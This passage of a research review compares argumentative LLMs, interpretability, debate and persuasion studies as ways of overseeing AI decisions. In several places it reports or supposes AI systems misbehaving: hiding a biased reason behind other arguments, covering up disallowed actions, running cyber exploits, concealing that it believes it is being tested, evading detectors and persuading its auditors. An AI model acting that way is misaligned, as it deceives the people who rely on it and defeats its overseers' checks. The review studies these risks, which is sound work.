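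A better defence of the method is that people can often judge an argument without knowing why the model wrote it. The loan applicant can check whether the bank's software failed, regardless of why the model mentioned the missed payments. Lindsay, Toni and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Argumentative LLMs for Legal Information Entailment*. They used ArgLLMs in COLIEE, a competition where systems answer legal questions, such as whether given articles of a statute imply a legal statement. The ArgLLMs were about as accurate as chain-of-thought and more accurate than over half of the official entries.

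Legal experts then reviewed 20 explanations from the statute task. In 17 of them, they found the arguments on the correct side both sound and faithful to the legal material. "Faithful" here means true to the law, not that the arguments reflect how the model reached its output. The finding also covers only the correct side of each debate, and a lawyer deciding whether to contest a verdict doesn't yet know which side that is. *Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning* (2026) builds ArgLLMs into a system of several agents for legal reasoning.

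### What an edit is guaranteed to do

An ArgLLM has a clearer advantage over a prompt when someone wants to change the verdict, because the effect of an edit is predictable. Every argument in the graph ultimately counts for or against the claim. An attack on an attacker counts for it, for example. In general, an argument is "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. Freedman and colleagues define two properties:

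- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

They prove that DF-QuAD has both properties. In one of their examples, an ArgLLM using Mixtral wrongly classified a claim as false. A user who spotted a fallacy in the attacking argument could change the verdict to "true" by lowering that argument's base score from 0.9 to 0.5.

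The guarantee covers the direction of a change in the claim's strength, but the change can be zero. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is already 1, so further attackers make no difference. Freedman and colleagues promise "a measurable effect on the output" in their introduction, which is more than they prove for DF-QuAD. The extended version defines stronger properties that require the claim's strength to change unless it has already reached the limit. The quadratic energy formula satisfies these properties and was nearly as accurate as DF-QuAD in their tests.

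The choice of formula can change the verdict even when the arguments and their scores stay the same. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter at 0.9 and two attackers at 0.5 each. DF-QuAD combines the attackers into 0.75, which is less than the support, so the claim rises to 0.575 and is judged true. Quadratic energy adds the attackers to get 1.0, which is more than the support, so the claim falls to 0.495 and is judged false.

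*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application. Users can move a slider to change an argument's score, add attackers and supporters, or type information into a chat for the system to turn into arguments. They can also upload PDFs for the model to draw on, and can choose among three formulas, including the two above. The app generates at most two layers of arguments to avoid overloading users. It is a prototype that works only with OpenAI's models and handles one user at a time.

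### Correcting every case at once

An edit to an ArgLLM's graph affects only the current case. If one parent persuades the bank that parental leave is not a career break, the next parent has to make the same argument again. Dejl, Williams and Toni call this local contestability. They call a method globally contestable if a correction made on one case can improve its results on others.

Their method, ArgEval, starts with policy documents instead of an individual case. A language model reads the documents, lists the possible decisions and builds a general argument graph for each one. Every argument has a condition for when it applies. For instance, one argument against brain surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of everyday functioning. For a new patient, the model extracts the relevant facts from the case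 description. The system then removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD scores each treatment.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients. The correct answers came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed and helped to develop. With Qwen3-30B, a model from 2025, the best version of ArgEval matched 88.2 per cent of these answers, compared with 86.3 per cent when they asked the model directly. It also generated about a quarter as much text, since it reuses the same graphs for every patient. But the results depended heavily on the settings and the model, and the worst version matched only 44.3 per cent. Letting the model score each treatment in advance reduced the share of correct answers in all eight comparisons. They suggest that a treatment can deserve a high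 score in general and still be wrong for a particular patient.

To test global contestability, Dejl and colleagues took a version that matched 80.1 per cent of the answers and examined one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. For radiotherapy, they slightly raised the scores of the arguments against it and lowered those of the arguments for it. For surgery, the graph contained the right objections, but the model had not identified them as applying to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The team therefore clarified the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract. After these changes, the match across all patients rose to 87.8 per cent.

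This is the strongest evidence so far that argument graphs can help people find and fix a mistake, since inspecting the graph led Dejl and colleagues to an error outside it. But the conditions were favourable, because they made the corrections themselves and knew the right answers. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so one fix could improve the results for 120 of them. The measure was also lenient. A score just below 0.5, such as the edited radiotherapy score, counted as correct whether the right answer was "maybe recommended" or "not recommended".

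### When the user is wrong

The formal properties hold whether or not the user's objection is correct. If a user lowers the score of a sound argument, the claim's strength moves in the direction the user wants, and a correct verdict can become a wrong one. With GPT-4o mini, ArgLLM judged about 81 per cent of the claims in TruthfulClaim correctly, so a user who overturned its verdicts at random would reverse about four correct verdicts for every mistake they fixed. Contesting improves accuracy only if users are right more often than the system in the cases they choose to overturn. The stakes are higher with ArgEval because a mistaken edit to a general graph can affect every patient who meets the argument's condition.

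*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar tension in legal decisions, where a decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments without being overly impressionable. The ArgLLM formula has no safeguard against undue influence, since it accepts any score the user enters. In the 2023 exchanges, the machine instead gave the person's arguments its own base scores. Returning to that method would protect correct verdicts from mistaken users, but an objection's success would again depend on a score that the language model produces for reasons nobody can inspect, and ArgLLMs were meant to remove that dependence.

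Freedman, Toni and colleagues suggest that experts in medicine, law and business could use ArgLLMs and contribute their own arguments, which should reduce the number of bad objections. In *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) propose checking whether a person's forecast of a future event fits that person's own arguments. Removing forecasts that failed this test improved accuracy consistently, for both people and language models. In separate experiments, however, people's judgements generally did not follow the coherence rule. A similar filter could catch some careless edits to an ArgLLM, but it would miss a user who reasons consistently from wrong facts.

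No one yet knows how often real users would improve a verdict and how often they would make it worse. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations in 2025, and Dejl, Williams and Toni still listed user studies as future work in March 2026.

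## Honesty, oversight and trust compared with interpretability research, 2025 to 2026

ArgLLMs let a person edit a debate that the machine has already written. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Toni co-wrote, argues that AI agents should build the argument graph with the person and revise it as the person objects. As in an ArgLLM, a language model proposes the arguments and a separate program with fixed rules decides which prevail. Each argument is linked to the passage it came from, so a reader can check whether the model made it up. When someone edits the graph, the program recalculates everything that depends on the edit.

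In their medical example, an agent recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a disease that the drug treats effectively. The physician enters an attack on the argument about effectiveness: the patient has a condition that makes the drug unsafe. The program carries the change through the graph and may now advise against the drug.

Even when a correction carries through the graph, whether it gets the weight it deserves depends on the rule for combining scores. Suppose the recommendation starts at 0.5, both reasons for the drug score 0.8 and the physician's objection to one of them scores 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, the rule in the original ArgLLMs, the objection lowers the recommendation only from 0.98 to 0.91, and no attack on the supporting arguments could push it below 0.5. If the physician attacks the recommendation directly, it falls to 0.53, which still favours prescribing. A doctor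 would treat the danger raised in the objection as decisive, but the formula weighs it against the combined support.

Vasileiou and colleagues distinguish their approach from ordinary XAI, which explains a decision that an opaque model has already made. They write that the model's reasoning remains a fixed black box even when users can ask "what if" questions. In an argumentative agent, the graph produces the decision, so people can inspect and change the reasoning. By this standard, SpArX is ordinary XAI, because it describes a network that has already reached its output. Toni's work has moved from explaining a neural network's decisions towards having a graph make the final decision. The claim that people can inspect and change the reasoning holds for the program that evaluates the graph, but the language model's reasons for proposing an argument remain as opaque as before.

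The paper has no experiments, and Vasileiou and colleagues list four questions that future studies would have to answer:

- Does the system save time, or does checking the arguments take longer than working alone?
- Do people and AI together make fewer errors, and justify their decisions better, than either does alone?
- How easily can people find and correct mistakes, and do the corrections carry through the reasoning properly?
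- Does the system reduce the user's mental effort or add to it?

Existing benchmarks mostly test single steps, such as extracting arguments from a text, but an argumentative agent chains several steps together. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models did well on individual steps of preparing an argumentative essay but worse when the steps were chained.

### Reading the model itself

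Other researchers think that making AI safe depends largely on reading and understanding a model's internal workings, a view called interpretability-centred safety. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives one of the best-known statements of this view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that many of AI's risks are consequences of its opacity. Training might give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it, and developers who can't see how the model works will struggle to rule this out. Questioning the model is unreliable because a deceptive model would lie, and Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists.

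Interpretability researchers hope to build an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of problems before a model's release. They look for features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to a recognisable concept, and for circuits, which show how features activate one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. By 2025 Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

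Features are useful for safety only if they help people find faults. Anthropic tested this by having one team plant a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and asking other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Amodei set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Interpretability researchers have since turned towards more immediate problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

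One reason is that there are now real cases of AI systems misbehaving. In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. By December 2026 Lindsey could point to AI systems that had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey also reports that models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

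*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that turns internal activations directly into text. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this.

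Interpretability also has a faithfulness problem here, because training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction and does not directly reward accurate ones. The two copies could in principle develop a code that reads like an explanation but means something else, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

### Where the two approaches differ

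Vasileiou and colleagues contrast their approach with XAI but don't discuss this line of research. The table compares the two programmes, using what each group has written about its own aims.

| | Argumentation | Interpretability-centred safety |
|---|---|---|
| What people inspect | Arguments in ordinary language, with their scores and links | Activations, features and circuits inside the model |
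| Who checks | The person affected, or a professional such as a doctor | Mainly researchers with access to the model's internals |
| What counts as success | People get wrong decisions corrected on stated grounds | Researchers find dangerous tendencies and trace their causes |
| If the model hides its reasons | People can still check the arguments against outside facts | The activations may reveal the reasons, if the tools can read them |

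The two programmes also overlap. Leofante and colleagues included mechanistic explanations among the means of contesting a decision, and a circuit is one such explanation. Suppose researchers found that a bank's model has a "career break" feature that suppresses its feature for continuous employment. The applicant who took parental leave would then have evidence of the link they want to dispute. Amodei mentions a similar use, noting that the legal requirement to explain mortgage decisions prevents lenders from using opaque models to make them.

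But the refused applicant cannot scan the bank's model, and a scan would not settle whether parental leave should count as a break in employment. Argumentation is better suited to that dispute, which is about what the bank should do. Interpretability is more useful for finding a tendency that nobody has yet thought to object to.

### Faithful explanations and honest systems

The difference matters most when a model's output omits the real reasons behind it. Suppose an ArgLLM assesses the claim that a bank should approve a loan, and its language model is biased against the applicant's postcode. The model writes a supporting argument about income and an attacking argument about missed payments, then scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the claim starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.2 and the bank refuses the loan. The graph faithfully explains how the formula reached 0.2, but it doesn't show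 that the postcode determined the scores.

Faithfulness is a property of an explanation, whereas honesty concerns what a system tries to make people believe. The biased model might not be dishonest, because it might not represent its own bias, just as people can sincerely give the wrong reason for a choice. But if a model did represent the postcode as its reason, and wrote about missed payments to keep the bank from noticing, it would be deceiving the bank, even though its explanation would pass every check on the formula. Toni has also co-written work on how to define deception by AI systems.

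The ArgLLM's design still limits what a dishonest model can do. The model's hidden reasons can affect the verdict only through the arguments and scores, which people can see. The officer may not know why the missed payments scored 0.9, but can lower the score after learning that the bank's software caused them. In a chain of thought, the model could write the same arguments and then ignore them when reaching its verdict.

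Omissions are harder to catch. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a community report that Vasileiou co-wrote, note that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing what to disclose, even if everything it discloses is true. They add that the guarantees of an argumentation formula depend on the arguments being accurate and complete. A reader can follow pointers to source text to check the arguments' accuracy, but not their completeness, because an argument that the model never wrote has no pointer. If the bank's records mention the software fault and the model leaves it out, the loan officer would have to search the records to notice.

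*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) suggests that the justification a language model gives for a verdict often differs from its earlier reasoning. The researchers gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. They classified the main type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, in the reasoning each model wrote before its verdict and in the justification it gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the type differed on at least 20 per cent of the dilemmas.

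This doesn't prove dishonesty, since a person may have several good reasons and present only one. The comparison is also incomplete, because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so Henselmans and colleagues left it out, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro they had only summaries written by the providers' systems. They then asked each model critical questions about both texts, and all the models defended their earlier reasoning better than their later justification. This supports Toni's view that questioning an explanation can reveal weaknesses that reading it does not, although a model that defends a reason well may still have acted on a different one.

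Interpretability could in principle go further by detecting the lie inside the model, but it can't yet do so reliably. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several unsolved problems. A detector might respond to what the model thinks the user believes rather than what the model itself believes. Detectors might also stop working on more capable models, or on models that have learned in training to evade detection. And if future models reason without producing text, features will be harder to interpret, because researchers currently do this mainly by looking at the words that activate them.

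### A formula or a judge

Debate is another way to oversee AI through arguments. Two AI models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Safety researchers have studied it as a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than the people checking them.

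An ArgLLM replaces the judge with a formula. Flattery and confusing arguments don't affect the formula itself, which gives the same verdict every time for the same graph. However, it uses scores that a language model assigned and doesn't check the arguments themselves. If eloquent but false arguments receive high scores, the error will carry over into the verdict. In the original ArgLLM, one model also writes both sides, so no opponent has an incentive to point out what the model omitted. Vasileiou and colleagues mention MArgE, a later method from Toni's group that combines arguments from several language models to reduce the effect of any one model's fabrications.

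Human or AI judges have problems too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a cooperative alternative on three sets of expert-level questions, using judges weaker than the models they judged. In a debate, each model had to keep defending its initial answer. In the alternative, the models looked for the specific point on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time after debates and 62.1 per cent after the cooperative exchanges. In the paper's formal setup, one of the two answers is correct, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

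Jiang and colleagues explain the gain by separating the ways an exchange can end. If the judge almost always accepts an answer that both models agree on, the judge's accuracy is roughly

P(both models agree on the right answer) + q × P(they still disagree),

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. For a judge with no relevant ability, q is 0.5. A debate always ends in disagreement, so this judge would be right half the time. Suppose instead that cooperating models agree on the right answer in 50 per cent of cases, agree on a wrong one in 20 per cent and still disagree in 30 per cent. The judge would then be right in 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 65 per cent of cases.

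The advantage disappears if the models are too often persuaded of the wrong answer. If they agreed on the right answer in only 30 per cent of cases and on a wrong one in 40 per cent, the judge's accuracy would fall to 45 per cent, lower than after a debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally reason in good faith and acknowledge that dishonest models would undermine both methods.

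The cooperative method resembles the exchanges that Rago, Li and Toni simulated in 2023, except that Jiang and colleagues could check the judges against known answers. Their results support letting participants change their minds, but the researchers were proposing an alternative to debate, and the results provide little evidence about formulas. They do not show that an ArgLLM would oversee a stronger model better than a judge would.

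### Trust and persuasion

The ADIX grant text presented mistrust of opaque AI as a reason to develop better explanations. A later study from Toni's group, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2025), suggests that people's trust can depend heavily on how an explanation looks. Rago, Pálfi and colleagues used QCancer, a statistical tool that predicts a patient's risk of cancer. They showed explanations of its predictions to members of the public, standing in for patients, and to medical students, standing in for doctors.

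Some participants saw explanations from SHAP and others saw explanations from Occlusion-1, a simpler method that measures how the prediction changes when an input is removed. The SHAP explanations were charts, while the Occlusion-1 explanations were either charts or text. Overall, people trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more and felt they understood them better. But when the researchers took format into account, only the text version did better than the SHAP charts. They concluded that the format of an explanation was often more important than its content.

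This favours argumentation to the extent that arguments are easy to put into words. It also makes trust a poor measure of an explanation's quality, because a bank could raise an applicant's trust by replacing a chart with a paragraph, without changing the decision or the reasons for it. The study did not test argument graphs, and it measured how well people felt they understood, which may differ from how well they could spot an error.

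In the forecasting study by Gorur, Rago and Toni, people generally didn't follow the coherence rule that made forecasts more accurate. An argument graph may therefore be most useful where it conflicts with people's intuitions, which may also be where they are least inclined to accept it.

If presentation can sway people, a skilled arguer could also sway them towards a mistake. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' views on UK policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped to choose the topics, had spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. On a 100-point agreement scale, the AI systems shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more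 than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real charity donations.

The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

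Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the people auditing it. They did not test this, and the AI systems in their study were following instructions to persuade. Still, the result raises a concern about any method in which a person and a machine argue until they agree. A loan officer who gives up an objection after a long exchange may have learned that it was wrong, or may have run out of replies. The arguments in a graph are short, and an officer can take as long as necessary over each one, which might remove some of the AI's advantage. But an agent that can add dozens of arguments in a second could restore it.

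Mirsky and colleagues argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, in which people delegate, check and intervene when they should, rather than maximum acceptance. To measure this, a study of argumentative agents would have to count how often people rejected wrong verdicts backed by convincing arguments and how often they overturned correct verdicts.
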